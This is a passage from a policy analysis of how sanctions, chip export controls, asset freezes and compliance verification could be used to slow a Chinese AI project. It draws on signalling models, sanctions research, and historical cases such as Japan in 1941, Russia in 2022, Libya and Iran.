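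DeepSeek has not published the foreign share of this money. Its largest known backers, such as Tencent and the battery maker CATL, are Chinese, so a tenth is probably a high estimate. If DeepSeek lost that tenth, or 15 billion yuan, and its compute fell in proportion to its budget, the delay would be 19 days, as in the blacklisting example, which also assumed one year of work left and a threefold yearly gain.

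| Foreign share of the budget | Delay if nobody replaces it | Delay if others replace half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 days | 4 days |
| 10% | 19 days | 9 days |
| 20% | 41 days | 19 days |
| 50% | 140 days | 53 days |

In practice, losing the foreign money in the example would probably not delay DeepSeek. It set out to raise 50 billion yuan in the second round, then doubled the target because investors offered much more. The extra 50 billion is more than three times the foreign money in the example. Losing money also slows a project only if the developer could have spent it on computing, and American controls already limit how many chips DeepSeek can buy.

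The calculation leaves out the contacts and advice that foreign investors also bring. A smaller developer that private investors no longer favour would be more vulnerable to financial restrictions, especially while share prices are falling. But a developer that was already struggling to raise money at home is unlikely to be the one that alarms US officials.

### Cautious banks and conflicting orders

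Banks often refuse more business than the law requires, because a mistake could cost them far more than any one customer brings in. After the United States imposed sanctions on Hong Kong's leader, Carrie Lam, in 2020, she said she had "piles of cash" at home because she had no bank account. American law did not directly forbid a Chinese bank to hold her salary in Hong Kong dollars, but no bank would take the risk.

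Banks' caution makes a sanctions threat more powerful and harder to control. In December 2023 President Biden threatened sanctions on foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's arms industry. Chinese banks then delayed or returned many Russian payments, including some for ordinary goods, and in March 2024 China's exports to Russia were about 15 percent lower than a year earlier. A similar threat over an AI project could lead banks to drop universities and small software firms unconnected to the project. The state making the threat also could not easily restore normal business as a reward for compliance, since banks may stay away after the threat ends.

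Chinese law can put a bank in conflict with foreign sanctions. Rules from January 2021 let the commerce ministry forbid companies to comply with foreign laws that it considers unjustified. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, passed that June, forbids anyone to help carry out discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens and organisations, and lets those harmed sue. If Washington told a British bank with branches in Shanghai and New York to close a Chinese AI developer's accounts, the developer could sue the bank in China if it obeyed, and the bank might lose its access to dollars if it refused. Many banks would look for an ordinary commercial excuse to drop the customer.

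The same law lets Beijing retaliate. In December 2025 China froze any assets that 20 American defence firms held in the country and barred Chinese organisations from dealing with them, in response to arms sales to Taiwan, according to Reuters' *China hits US defence firms with sanctions over arms sales to Taiwan* (2025). A week after the trade-secret sanctions of October 2026, the commerce ministry published draft rules that would let it bar foreign companies accused of stealing Chinese secrets from investing or trading in China. According to Steptoe, the ministry could lift the penalties if the company stopped the infringement or paid compensation.

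American AI laboratories have few assets in China and raise their money elsewhere. Anthropic alone raised more than $80 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to the Taiwanese summary. Beijing could put more pressure on an owner with other businesses in China. Elon Musk, for example, controls xAI, and his car company Tesla made about half of its cars in Shanghai in 2024. Freezing that factory would punish Musk but would not deny xAI any of its chips.

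### Payments without dollars

A developer can avoid American banks by paying in yuan, and China has run its own system for international yuan payments since 2015. The developer would pay for Chinese chips, electricity and salaries in yuan anyway. Foreign computing is harder to pay for, because a Malaysian data centre that accepts yuan may still need dollars to repay loans and buy Nvidia chips.

Secondary sanctions can punish a bank for serving a customer in any currency, so switching currencies does not protect it. Much of the trade between China and Russia was already in yuan and roubles when Chinese banks began to refuse Russian payments. Over time, though, each use of these sanctions gives companies another reason to build payment channels that no American bank can see or stop.

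### Losses for the sender

A freeze can also prevent the sanctioning state's own investors from selling their holdings. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is one of China's largest AI developers, and the American trading firm Susquehanna has owned roughly 15 percent of it. That stake was worth about $50 billion at the $330 billion valuation ByteDance used for a share buyback in 2025. If Washington imposed blocking sanctions on ByteDance, Susquehanna could not sell its shares without a licence, while ByteDance would keep the money investors had paid it for shares years earlier.

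Sanctions may also harm companies that depend on the target's products. In April 2018 the US Treasury imposed blocking sanctions on the Russian businessman Oleg Deripaska and companies he controlled, including the aluminium maker Rusal. The price of aluminium rose by about 30 percent within two weeks, and the Treasury repeatedly postponed the date by which customers had to stop dealing with Rusal. It lifted the sanctions on the company in January 2019, after Deripaska had given up control. Rusal could get the sanctions lifted by changing its owner and still make aluminium, an option Zhipu does not have.

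### How much delay, and what Beijing learns

Securities bans and outbound investment rules would delay a leading Chinese developer by days, if at all. A full asset freeze could cause a much longer delay, mainly because it would also cut off the developer's access to computing. If foreign data centres closed a blocked developer's accounts to protect their own access to dollars and American chips, the delay could resemble the one Moonshot fears from limits on rented chips. Officials adding up the effects of both measures should count that delay only once, since the freeze adds little where the chip rules already work.

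The outbound rules are weak evidence of American resolve. They have cost the United States less each year as its investors have left China, and they apply to a whole industry regardless of how any one project behaves. *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bessent said the new draft is meant to stop adversaries "from using U.S. investment to develop critical technologies". That aim is to deny adversaries investment, and it includes no promise to let US investors return to a company that slows its AI development.

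Blocking a major developer would show more resolve, because American investors and cloud companies would immediately lose money. Three months after Bessent raised that possibility, Washington instead sanctioned an obscure start-up and its alleged backers, which may have led Beijing to conclude that the larger companies were safe. Sanctioning one of China's biggest state banks would show even more resolve, but it would also disrupt the trade of thousands of American companies, so Beijing has reason to doubt that Washington would do it over a single laboratory.

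## Whether economic pressure signals resolve or reluctance to fight

When a government cuts off a rival's chips or money, the rival must guess what the government will do if the project continues. The measure may be a step towards an attack, or the government may have chosen it because it is unwilling to attack. A rival that expects only trade restrictions can stockpile and keep working, while one that expects an attack may bargain, hide the project or strike first.

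### The case for each reading

One interpretation is that sanctions are a costly signal of resolve. Game Theory 101's *Costly Signaling* explains that they waste something valuable, so a government that cares little about the issue will not want to impose them.

*Signals or substitutes?* (Neuman 2016) gives three reasons to read sanctions as a sign of reluctance to fight, not of resolve. Governments often use sanctions in minor disputes where force would be excessive, so their use does not show that a dispute is serious. Sanctions also let a leader who does not want to fight satisfy voters who want action. And a leader who was ready to fight could have threatened force directly, so the target has reason to wonder why he didn't.

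The two arguments are partly about different things. Giving up sales is good evidence that a government will accept economic losses, but much weaker evidence that it will accept casualties. A rival could reasonably conclude that Washington will keep its chip ban for ten years but never bomb a data centre.

In the Gulf crisis of 1990–91, Iraq had grounds to read sanctions as a sign of either resolve or reluctance to fight. The UN Security Council imposed them four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and American troops began arriving in Saudi Arabia. *What Economic Sanctions Signal* (Venteicher, 2009) treats these sanctions as one step in a gradual sequence towards war. But in January 1991 opponents of war in Congress argued for giving the sanctions more time, and the Senate authorised force by only 52 votes to 47, five days before the bombing began. Saddam Hussein could have taken that debate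 as a sign that Washington would settle for sanctions.

### How far a rival should change its mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows when each reading is right. Call a sender resolute if it would use force should milder pressure fail. Let p be the rival's belief, before the measure, that the sender is resolute. Let r be the chance that a resolute sender would impose the measure, and i the chance that an irresolute one would. Once the rival sees the measure, its belief should be

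p·r / (p·r + (1−p)·i).

Suppose the rival initially thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the sender is resolute. Out of 100 such senders, 40 would be resolute and 60 would not. If 90 percent of the resolute senders and 60 percent of the others impose the measure, 36 of each kind do so, and seeing the measure raises the rival's estimate to 50 percent. The other rows of the table change only how often each kind of sender acts.

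| Measure | Resolute senders who impose it | Irresolute senders who impose it | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 60% | 50% |
| So costly that irresolute senders usually avoid it | 90% | 15% | 80% |
| One that resolute senders usually skip in favour of force | 30% | 60% | 25% |

How much a measure changes the rival's belief depends on the ratio between the two percentages. Even a very expensive measure is no evidence of resolve if irresolute senders would impose it as often as resolute ones, perhaps because their voters like it. In the last row, the measure lowers the rival's belief that the sender is resolute, as Neuman's argument predicts.

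A rival also learns something when an expected measure does not come. In the first row, only four of the 40 resolute senders hold back, compared with 24 of the 60 irresolute ones. If the sender holds back, the rival's estimate of the probability that the sender is resolute should fall from 40 to 14 percent. Once a measure has become routine, the rival learns much more from its absence than from its use.

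Real sanctions rarely resemble the second row. Venteicher finds a correlation of only 0.11 (1 would be a perfect match) between what a sanction costs the sender and how committed the sender is to the dispute. Governments of every kind try to design sanctions that hurt the target and spare themselves.

Carrying out a threat seems more informative than cost. In Venteicher's analysis of the TIES sanctions data for 1971 to 2000, 118 of 128 strongly committed senders (92 percent) imposed the sanction after the target defied the threat, compared with 29 of 95 weakly committed ones (31 percent). With those figures in the formula, a belief of 40 percent rises to 67 percent. However, commitment here means how much the sender cared about the issue, not its readiness to fight over it. Knowing whether the sender followed through may also have influenced the people who scored commitment.

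### How often force follows sanctions

The best-known statistical test is *Sanctions, Signals, and Militarized Conflict* (Lektzian and Sprecher, 2007), which covers sanctions from 1948 to 1998. It finds that military force is significantly more likely after a sanction, especially when the sender is a democracy.

Their explanation combines the two readings. Democratic leaders face pressure at home to choose sanctions that cost their own voters little. The target takes the low cost as a sign of weakness and refuses to give way. But the leaders have committed themselves in public and would look bad if they retreated, so they are prepared to fight and the dispute escalates.

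Venteicher objects that targets know every sender tries to keep its costs down, so they have little reason to see a cheap sanction as a sign of weakness. He argues that governments try cheaper tools before more expensive ones. Both explanations predict the same pattern of sanctions followed by force, so that pattern alone can't show which is right.

His counts give an idea of its size. They use militarised interstate disputes, a category that includes threats and displays of force as well as fighting. Such a dispute followed within a year in 183 of 639 sanctions cases, or 29 percent. The share for pairs of countries without sanctions was about 1 percent. The end of the Cold War changed the picture considerably:

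| | 1971–89 | 1990–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions cases | 198 | 441 |
| Share followed by a militarised dispute | 47% | 21% |
| Militarised disputes | 598 | 317 |
| Share preceded by a sanction | 10% | 40% |

Venteicher emphasises the rise from 10 to 40 percent, which suggests that governments increasingly tried sanctions before using force. But a country under sanctions needs to know how often force follows, and the share of sanctions followed by a dispute fell by more than half. About 93 were followed by a dispute in each period, while the total number of sanctions more than doubled. This fits Neuman's point that governments now use sanctions in many quarrels they would never fight over.

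The sender's commitment mattered too. Among senders that threatened a sanction and then imposed it, 27 moderately committed and 46 strongly committed ones went on to a militarised dispute, but no weakly committed ones did. Senders that imposed sanctions without a threat went on to a dispute more often (36 percent of cases) than those that threatened first (22 percent). Perhaps the most determined governments skip the threat, or perhaps a threat gives both sides a chance to understand each other.

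None of these percentages estimates the chance that the United States would attack a Chinese data centre. Most militarised disputes never become wars, and few of the targets had nuclear weapons.

### Why sanctions can precede fighting without causing it

Countries with serious quarrels are more likely both to impose sanctions and to fight. In a hypothetical set of 100 serious quarrels and 1,000 mild ones, the sender imposes sanctions in 60 percent of the serious quarrels and 10 percent of the mild ones. Fighting breaks out in 30 percent of the serious quarrels and 2 percent of the mild ones, whether or not the sender imposes sanctions.

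| | Quarrels | Fights | Share that lead to fighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| With sanctions | 160 | 20 | 12.5% |
| Without sanctions | 940 | 30 | 3.2% |

Fighting is almost four times as common after sanctions, although the sanctions caused none of it. Drezner argues that governments are more willing to sanction a country when they anticipate frequent conflict with it, which is a reason to expect the same pattern in real data. Fighting can also cause sanctions, since many governments impose them in response to shooting that has already started. The selection effect also contributes, because governments mainly end up imposing sanctions in disputes that were already hard to settle.

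Researchers can adjust for some of this by comparing countries with similar trade, alliances and military strength, but nobody has a good measure of how badly two governments want the same thing. Some evidence points the other way. Petrescu (2007) finds that countries in a militarised dispute were less likely to enter another if somebody had sanctioned a participant.

An official in Washington needs to know whether a chip ban would make war more likely, so causation is crucial. An analyst in Beijing who only wants to predict American behaviour can use a correlation without knowing its cause, but only if the analyst learns something new from it. In the example, someone who already knows that a quarrel is serious should put the chance of fighting at 30 percent with or without sanctions. Chinese officials have long known that their rivalry with the United States is serious.

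### Whether sanctions change a target's beliefs

In *International Signaling and Economic Sanctions*, Whang and Kim (2015) test whether sanctions signal resolve. They model each crisis as a game in which the sender imposes sanctions or does nothing, the target yields or resists, and the sender then escalates or backs down. They estimate the payoffs that best explain what governments did in 183 sanctions cases, all with a major power as the sender, and calculate how much a rational target would have learned about the sender's resolve.

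Targets learned almost nothing about a sender's resolve from sanctions. On average, a target would have put the chance of escalation at about 42 percent beforehand and would hardly have changed that estimate after sanctions, because resolute and irresolute senders imposed them about equally often. When the researchers apply the same approach to military challenges, targets revise their beliefs much more. The researchers conclude that sanctions cost senders too little to distinguish the determined from those who are bluffing.

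This result is compatible with the finding that force often follows sanctions, because a target may already have expected trouble. But the model uses targets' actions to calculate what they should have believed, without evidence of what any leader thought. It also leaves out threats, so it may miss information that the target got before the sanctions began. And because the result is an average, a target could still learn a good deal from an unusually costly measure.

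Third countries may take more notice. *Sanctioning violence* (Peterson and Drury, 2011) found that, between 1914 and 2000, a state under sanctions was more likely to face a military challenge from a country that had not imposed them, particularly when the sanctions came from a large democracy. Yet Venteicher found no sign that American sanctions changed how other governments dealt with the United States.

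### Sanctions in place of a preventive war

A government may also impose sanctions because it is willing to fight but would rather not. In *Sanctions and Preventive War*, McCormack and Pascoe (2017) model a state that fears a rival's growing power and might attack while it still has the advantage. In their model, sanctions that slow the rival's growth remove the need to attack, provided they are neither too weak nor too strong.

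To illustrate, suppose a war now would be worth 45 points to the sender and 25 to the target, and each side attacks if it expects peace to be worth less to it than war.

| Sanctions | What the sender expects from peace | What the target expects from peace | Who attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 70 | The sender |
| Weak | 35 | 55 | The sender |
| Moderate | 50 | 40 | Nobody |
| Very harsh | 75 | 15 | The target |

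Weak sanctions leave the rival growing too fast. Very harsh ones weaken it so much that the sender has no reason ever to lift them. The rival knows this, so it may fight before it gets any weaker. Peace Science Digest's *Sanctions as a Tool for Peace* likewise concludes from the research that moderate sanctions lower the chance of war, while weak or extremely destructive ones can raise it.

An AI project that could give its owner lasting dominance is this kind of shift in power. If Washington is restricting chips to avoid having to attack, Beijing should not take the restrictions as proof that Washington would never attack. The danger of an attack would grow if the restrictions stopped working, for example because smugglers or Chinese factories replaced the missing chips.

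The evidence for the theory is a formal model and two historical cases, not a statistical test. According to the course notes *Sanctions, Aid, and Conflict*, McCormack and Pascoe also suggested that the Western sanctions of 2014 stopped Russia from going on to seize Kyiv. Nobody can observe what Russia would have done without those sanctions, and in 2022 it tried to take Kyiv while still under sanctions.

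### Japan's shrinking oil supply in 1941

In July 1941 Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, where they could threaten the oil-rich Dutch East Indies. On 26 July President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States, and Britain and the Dutch colonial government took similar steps. Roosevelt seems to have meant to let some oil through, but the officials who controlled the frozen money would not release any to pay for it, so the freeze became a complete oil embargo. Japan had been getting about 80 percent of its oil from the United States.

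The navy's chief of staff told the emperor that Japan had enough oil for about two years, or 18 months if it went to war. Japan's leaders could previously put off a decision without running out of fuel, but now each month of talks used up about a twenty-fourth of the stock. The navy also expected its strength to fall from about 70 percent of the American fleet's in 1941 to about 30 percent by 1944, because the United States was building ships quickly.

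In early September the Japanese government decided to finish preparing for war by late October. On 20 November it offered to withdraw its troops from southern Indochina in return for oil. The United States replied six days later that Japan should leave all of Indochina and China. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December.

Many Japanese planners assumed that the United States would fight if Japan seized British and Dutch colonies, so they did not take the embargo as a sign of weakness. Their belief in American resolve made them strike sooner, and it is one reason they attacked the American fleet at the outset. Japan might have gone to war eventually without the embargo, since it was already fighting in China and wanted the resources of South-East Asia. But the embargo gave it a deadline, and its leaders would not accept the terms for getting the oil back.

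A chip ban sets a looser deadline than an oil embargo, because chips are not used up like oil. A Chinese developer could run its existing machines for years, but its position relative to its American competitors would still worsen as they added chips. Chinese leaders who thought the winner of the AI race would dominate them might prefer an early confrontation to a late one.

Taiwan's chip factories are a rough counterpart to the oil fields. Japan could hope to use the fields it captured, but China probably could not run captured factories for long without foreign equipment, parts and chemicals. It could still stop them from supplying the United States, which relies on them more than China now does. Tight chip controls would not necessarily lead to war. Targets also exaggerate how they will respond. Venteicher notes that in April 2009 North Korea said it would treat any sanctions over its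 rocket launch as a declaration of war. The Security Council tightened its sanctions that month and again in June, but North Korea did not go to war.

### Threatening Russia while ruling out troops

The warnings to Russia in 2021–22 carried the opposite risk, that Russia would not expect the United States to fight. President Biden threatened Putin with strong economic measures in a video call on 7 December 2021, and told reporters the next day that unilateral use of American force was "not in the cards right now".

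Biden's statement that American troops would not fight for Ukraine was easy to believe, because a government that might fight usually prefers to keep its enemy guessing. Suppose Moscow had initially seen a 40 percent chance that they would fight. If 5 percent of governments that meant to fight would publicly rule it out, compared with 60 percent of those that did not, the statement should have lowered Moscow's estimate to about 5 percent. A sanctions threat could then do little to raise it. Biden had good reason to rule out fighting, since a war between the two largest nuclear powers would have been a catastrophe, but this meant the economic threat had to deter Russia without help from a military one.

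Ukraine asked the West to impose sanctions before the invasion, and doing so would at least have proved that the West would accept the cost. Secretary of State Blinken answered that imposing them early would remove their power to deter. US officials also gave conflicting accounts of the sanctions' purpose. Vice-President Kamala Harris said on 20 February that it was deterrence. On the day of the invasion, Biden said that "no one expected the sanctions to prevent anything from happening".

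Russia's leaders appear to have underestimated even the economic threat. Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, nearly half the total. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov later said that nobody who had tried to predict the sanctions could have imagined the freeze. If that was true, Putin invaded without knowing how severe the sanctions would be. A more specific threat might have been a stronger deterrent, but it would also have given Russia time to move the money.

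In *Can sanctions deter wars?*, Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2026) use a model of trade and diplomacy to estimate how different sanctions would have changed the probability of war. They find that the fall in Ukraine's trade with Russia after the annexation of Crimea in 2014 reduced the economic damage Ukraine would suffer in a war but made conflict more likely. Trade gives both sides something to lose, so each cut in the chip trade between China and the United States may likewise leave less to threaten later.

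### What American chip policy could tell a Chinese analyst

A Chinese analyst looking for signs of American resolve would notice that Washington has repeatedly treated its controls as something to trade. It restored H20 sales in a deal over magnets, allowed H200 sales in return for a share of the revenue, and held back an approved listing of DeepSeek to avoid a quarrel.

Suppose the analyst's belief that the sender is resolute had reached 50 percent after a ban on some chip. If 10 percent of resolute senders and 40 percent of irresolute ones would lift such a ban within months, without any change in the target's AI work, then lifting it should lower the belief to 20 percent, half the 40 percent at which the example began. PoliSciData's *US Backdowns Undermine Sanctions* summarises research by Timothy Peterson, which found that countries were less likely to give in to American sanctions threats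 after earlier empty ones.

Analysts should be careful about using these chip deals to predict whether Washington would use force. Washington traded the H20s while it was thinking about market share, minerals and military advantage, and when no laboratory seemed weeks away from superintelligence. It might behave very differently if one did. Resolute and irresolute governments could both have made the same deals, in which case the deals are almost worthless as evidence about an attack.

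The November 2026 limit on rented chips could signal either resolve or reluctance to fight, because its announcement credited the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale sees a split between agencies behind this wording, which would make the rule easier to reverse. But the wording could also mean that the rule has unusually strong support, since the National Security Council works directly for the president and Bessent, who runs the Treasury, has also spoken for the administration on AI talks with China. If the officials who might trade the rule away are the ones who wanted it, Beijing may find it harder to bargain over than the earlier controls.

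Comments on the rule are due 60 days after publication, around 18 January 2027, and existing data centres need licences by 17 February. If BIS refuses most of those licences and accepts the losses to American chip sales, the analyst should become more confident that the controls will last. If it grants licences generously, or if the rule is softened in exchange for minerals, the analyst should become less confident. Neither outcome would be strong evidence about Washington's willingness to use force, because BIS describes the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions, and its announcement gives no indication of what Washington would do if a Chinese project continued despite them.

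An American analyst faces the same difficulty in interpreting China's actions. Beijing's suspension of its mineral controls suggests that it is willing to bargain over minerals, but the analyst cannot tell from this whether Beijing would attack an American data centre if it feared losing its independence.

### What Beijing seems to infer

There is little public evidence of what Chinese leaders conclude. Researchers could study American beliefs during the Berlin crisis because the White House papers are now open, but no comparable records are available for Beijing's AI policy. Official complaints about the chip rules show what China wants Washington to hear, and academics quoted in the press may not know what the leadership thinks.

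China's own sanctions are indirect evidence of how it might interpret American pressure. *Just Do It* (2024), a study based on Chinese-language sources, finds that Beijing often imposes sanctions without announcing them, mainly so that it can deny breaking trade rules. Beijing tends to be explicit only when it can plausibly claim a national security exception, as it does over American arms sales to Taiwan. The study adds that carrying out a vague sanction may signal stronger resolve. Chinese officials may not judge the United States by the same standard, but if they do, they will pay more attention to licences that BIS refuses than to speeches about them.

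Beijing has acted as if it expects the chip controls to last in some form. It has discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's chips and paid for domestic replacements, although it might have done both anyway for industrial reasons. It kept its mineral ban suspended after the November rule, which suggests that it still expects to gain something by bargaining.

A government that expected a missile attack would prepare differently. It would put data centres underground or spread them out, place air defences near the largest ones and keep spare chips elsewhere. Satellites could detect some of this, but analysts would have to interpret it cautiously, because developers also spread out their data centres to find cheap electricity, and a government might protect an important site without expecting an attack soon.

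## Ordering the measures, checking compliance and lifting them

A government that has chosen its measures still has to decide when to use each one. Before using any of them, it should also decide what it would accept as compliance and how it would convince the rival that complying will end the pressure.

### Gradual or sudden pressure

One option is to start with a warning and add a harsher measure after each refusal. MIRI notes that escalating in steps gives the target a chance to back down and lets the sender find out whether a mild measure works before trying a severe one. But each step also gives the target time to prepare, as when Huawei filled its warehouses in 2019.

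Suppose a Chinese developer doubles its compute every six months, improves its methods threefold a year, and will reach a feared capability in 15 months if nobody interferes. If the United States stopped all deliveries of new chips today without notice, the developer would reach that capability 10.6 months late. If the United States announced the ban three months ahead and the developer ordered no extra chips, the delay would be 7.3 months. If the developer used the notice to bring forward deliveries due in the three months after the ban began, the delay would be 4.3 months.

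Sudden pressure has its own drawbacks. The rival gets no chance to comply first, and if the intelligence about its project is wrong, the sender has hurt its own exporters for nothing. Once the sender has cut off chips, rented computing and money together, it can do little more than offer relief or threaten force. A rival cut off all at once may also decide to fight while it still can, as Japan did in 1941.

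The sender can impose the slow-acting measures early and without notice, and hold back one that works quickly as its remaining threat.

### A timetable for a project 15 months away

In this example, about three-quarters of the project's work falls in the last six months, when the developer has the most chips and the best methods. This timing affects a ban on new chips very differently from the closure of rented accounts. The table assumes that the developer rents half its compute abroad and that the other half keeps doubling every six months after the developer loses the rented half.

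| Month in which the measure takes effect | Delay if no new chips arrive | Delay if the rented half disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.6 months | 3.2 months |
| 3 | 7.3 months | 3.1 months |
| 6 | 4.4 months | 3.0 months |
| 9 | 2.0 months | 2.6 months |
| 12 | 0.5 months | 1.8 months |

At first, each month of waiting takes about a month off the delay a chip ban can cause. Closing the accounts works almost as well in month nine as today, so it makes sense to save that step for later. It also works better after a ban, because the developer cannot buy replacements for the chips it was renting. If new chips stopped arriving in month three and the rented half disappeared in month nine, the total delay would be about 13 months.

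The sender must also allow for the time between a decision and its first effect. The next table uses assumed lead times and an arbitrary target of at least two months' delay.

| Measure | Assumed time to take effect | Latest month to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on new chips | 3 months | 6 |
| Enforcement by host countries, if a quarter of the banned chips still gets through | 6 months | 0 |
| Closing rented accounts | 1 month | 10 |
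| Blacklisting one company, costing the project a tenth of its compute | 2 months | Never delays it by two months |
| Ban on American investment | 6 months | Never delays it by two months |
| Controls on chipmaking equipment | 2 years or more | Already too late |

Washington would therefore have to approach the host countries immediately. Even then, their help would arrive three months after a ban decided on the same day took effect. An envoy could deliver a private demand while officials prepared the ban, and this would lose no time unless the rival began to stockpile. If the ban were ready today, delaying it for a month of talks would reduce its effect by about 1.1 months. A ban on power equipment has no fixed place in the order because it does the most damage when imposed just before a delivery.

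The estimate of 15 months is the least reliable number here. If the project were nine months from completion, a ban decided in month six would take effect just as the project finished. Officials should plan from the early end of their range of estimates, even though this means they will sometimes act against a project that was never close to completion.

### Checking that the rival has stopped

A complete shutdown of a data centre is fairly easy to recognise from outside. Electricity use collapses, and infrared satellites can detect that the cooling equipment has stopped giving off heat. If the owner instead complies with a cap on training, the data centre may look the same as before, because the owner can use the chips to serve customers. To check a cap, somebody has to go inside or attach instruments to the machines.

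*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests checking only for large training runs, because nobody yet understands the dangers well enough to define and ban dangerous development. Inspectors would first exclude hardware that could not support such a run, such as personal computers. They would then check how owners use the remaining chips.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, separate what a developer declares from what it might hide. Inspectors have to confirm that the declared work is what the developer claims, that it accounts for all the chips in known data centres, and that there are no secret ones. Baker and colleagues describe six ways to gather evidence:

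- security features inside the chips that record what they do;
- devices that intercept data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure power use and similar signals, combined with tests that repeat part of the declared work;
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- ordinary intelligence work.

In a repeat test, the developer might hand over copies of a model saved at several points in its training, along with the data it used between them. Inspectors would pick a few stretches of training at random, run them again on a computer both sides trust, and check whether the results match the saved copies. They would then use power readings to check whether the declared work accounts for all the electricity used.

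Small errors in those readings can hide a lot of computing. If inspectors could account for 95 percent of the work at a site with 100,000 H100s, the developer could secretly use the equivalent of 5,000 chips. These would perform about 3 × 10^25 operations in six months at 40 percent of peak speed, nine times as many as DeepSeek-V3's training took. That would be a minor breach of a cap of 10^27 operations but a serious breach of a ban on all large training.

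The methods that rely on people could start soonest, but their success depends on whether someone discloses what they know. Baker and colleagues expect developers to be able to evade the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Using chip features would also require China to trust American chips to report accurately on Chinese work. The whole scheme covers the use of thousands of chips for months, so it would miss smaller experiments that lead to better AI methods. It could also miss hidden chips, since nobody knows how many have been smuggled into China.

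A sender with 15 months cannot wait for better instruments, so it would do better to demand something that existing methods can check, such as the complete shutdown of named data centres or a limit on chips that a foreign operator can count. It can also announce that it will treat a refusal to admit inspectors as a violation, as governments do in nuclear non-proliferation. The two governments have not yet reached even this stage. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither has explained how anyone would monitor their November understanding.

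### Why a target may not expect relief

A target has a reason to yield only if yielding changes what happens to it. Let H be the harm from continued pressure and C the cost of complying. Let d be the chance that the pressure continues if the target defies the demand, and k the chance that it continues anyway if the target complies. The target gains by complying only if

(d − k)·H > C.

Suppose the pressure would cost the target 100 points, complying would cost it 40, and defiance has a 90 percent chance of bringing continued pressure. If the target thinks there is only a 20 percent chance that pressure will continue after it complies, complying reduces the expected cost of pressure by 70 points, which is more than the 40 it loses by complying, so it should yield. If it thinks the chance is 70 percent, the reduction is only 20 points and it should refuse. Even if defiance were certain to bring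 continued pressure, the reduction would rise only to 30. If the target thinks pressure is as likely to continue after compliance as after defiance, it has no reason to yield, however harsh the sanctions.

In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Matthew Cebul, Allan Dafoe and Nuno Monteiro tested the role of assurances. In March 2018 they asked 1,028 Americans to advise their government in an imaginary crisis set in 2025. China demanded that the United States recognise China's claim to islands that Japan administers, and threatened to put pressure on American forces in the region if it refused. The researchers randomly varied whether respondents read that China or the United States was the stronger military power there, and whether China had kept an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam or had pressed Vietnam for more.

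Respondents who read that China had kept its deal were about 13 percent less willing to resist. They had more faith in China's promise of restraint and took its threat just as seriously. Greater Chinese power made the threat more believable and the promise less believable, but in this scenario the effect on the threat was about twice as large, so a stronger China still met less resistance overall. A stronger China could meet more resistance if the target already believes the threat.

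The respondents were ordinary citizens who risked nothing, and national leaders might react differently. The experiment also concerned islands, while an AI project could decide which country is stronger in future. A target that gives up such a project may be less able to resist the next demand, so the coercing state's good record in smaller disputes might reassure it less.

Pauly, of Brown University, gives three reasons why targets expect punishment after they comply, and a remedy for each. A sender with several demands can keep up the pressure over the others after the target meets one. It can ease this worry by tying each penalty to a single demand. Other governments or domestic opponents may impose penalties of their own, so the sender has to show that it controls them. A concession can also reveal secrets that invite new demands. The sender can reduce that fear by showing the target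 what it already knows.

All three problems affect American chip controls. Washington justifies the controls by China's military modernisation as well as by AI, so it would still have a reason to keep them if training halted. Congress or the Dutch government could maintain restrictions that the president wanted to lift. A Chinese developer that declared all its data centres would give Washington a list of places to sanction or attack.

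### Libya in 2003 and Iran in 2015

In December 2003 the Libyan leader, Muammar Gaddafi, agreed to give up his country's nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* recounts that he repeatedly asked for, and received, assurances from Washington that it would not try to overthrow him. Libya let the United States take away its nuclear equipment, and Washington lifted most of its sanctions in 2004. In 2011, when Gaddafi used force against an uprising, the United States and its allies bombed his forces, and rebels killed him that October.

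It is debatable whether this broke the American promise, because the allies intervened over the uprising, not Libya's weapons. Other governments still noticed what had happened to a leader who disarmed. North Korea's foreign ministry said the bargain had been a way to disarm Libya before attacking it.

Iran's 2015 agreement with six powers required much less. Iran limited its uranium enrichment and admitted inspectors in return for relief from sanctions, but it kept some of its centrifuges running and put others in storage. President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. Iran began to exceed those limits a year later. The United Nations' *No Agreement on Way Forward, UN Political Chief Tells Security Council* records that Iran stopped carrying out its commitments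 in February 2021, and that by October 2025 inspectors had no information about the state of its enriched uranium.

Gaddafi could not quickly rebuild what he had given up, while Iran could respond to the American withdrawal by enriching more uranium. A target will more readily accept an agreement it can reverse, but such an agreement gives the sender less lasting security. A pause in AI training is closer to the Iranian case, because the developer keeps its chips, staff and half-trained model and could resume within days if the sender broke its word. But it could not recover the lost time if its competitors had kept working.

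### Making relief believable

If each side delivers its part of a bargain in small steps, neither loses much when the other stops. Washington might renew a foreign data centre's licence to serve a Chinese developer one month at a time, after each month of verified restraint. If one side then broke its promise, the other would lose about a month, whereas a developer that paused for a year before receiving anything could lose the whole year.

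Lifting measures in small steps doesn't settle which side acts first. In June 2026, during the war that had begun in February, the United States and Iran signed an interim deal. The deal let Iran sell oil immediately and called for it to dilute its highly enriched uranium, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). It expired in August without ending the conflict, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *L'Iran dit n'avoir « plus rien à discuter » avec les États-Unis* (2026). Khaleej Times' *Washington, Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (2026) reports that by November, Iran wanted an American naval blockade lifted and its frozen money released before serious talks, while Washington wanted both sides to act at the same time and Iran to make nuclear commitments from the start.

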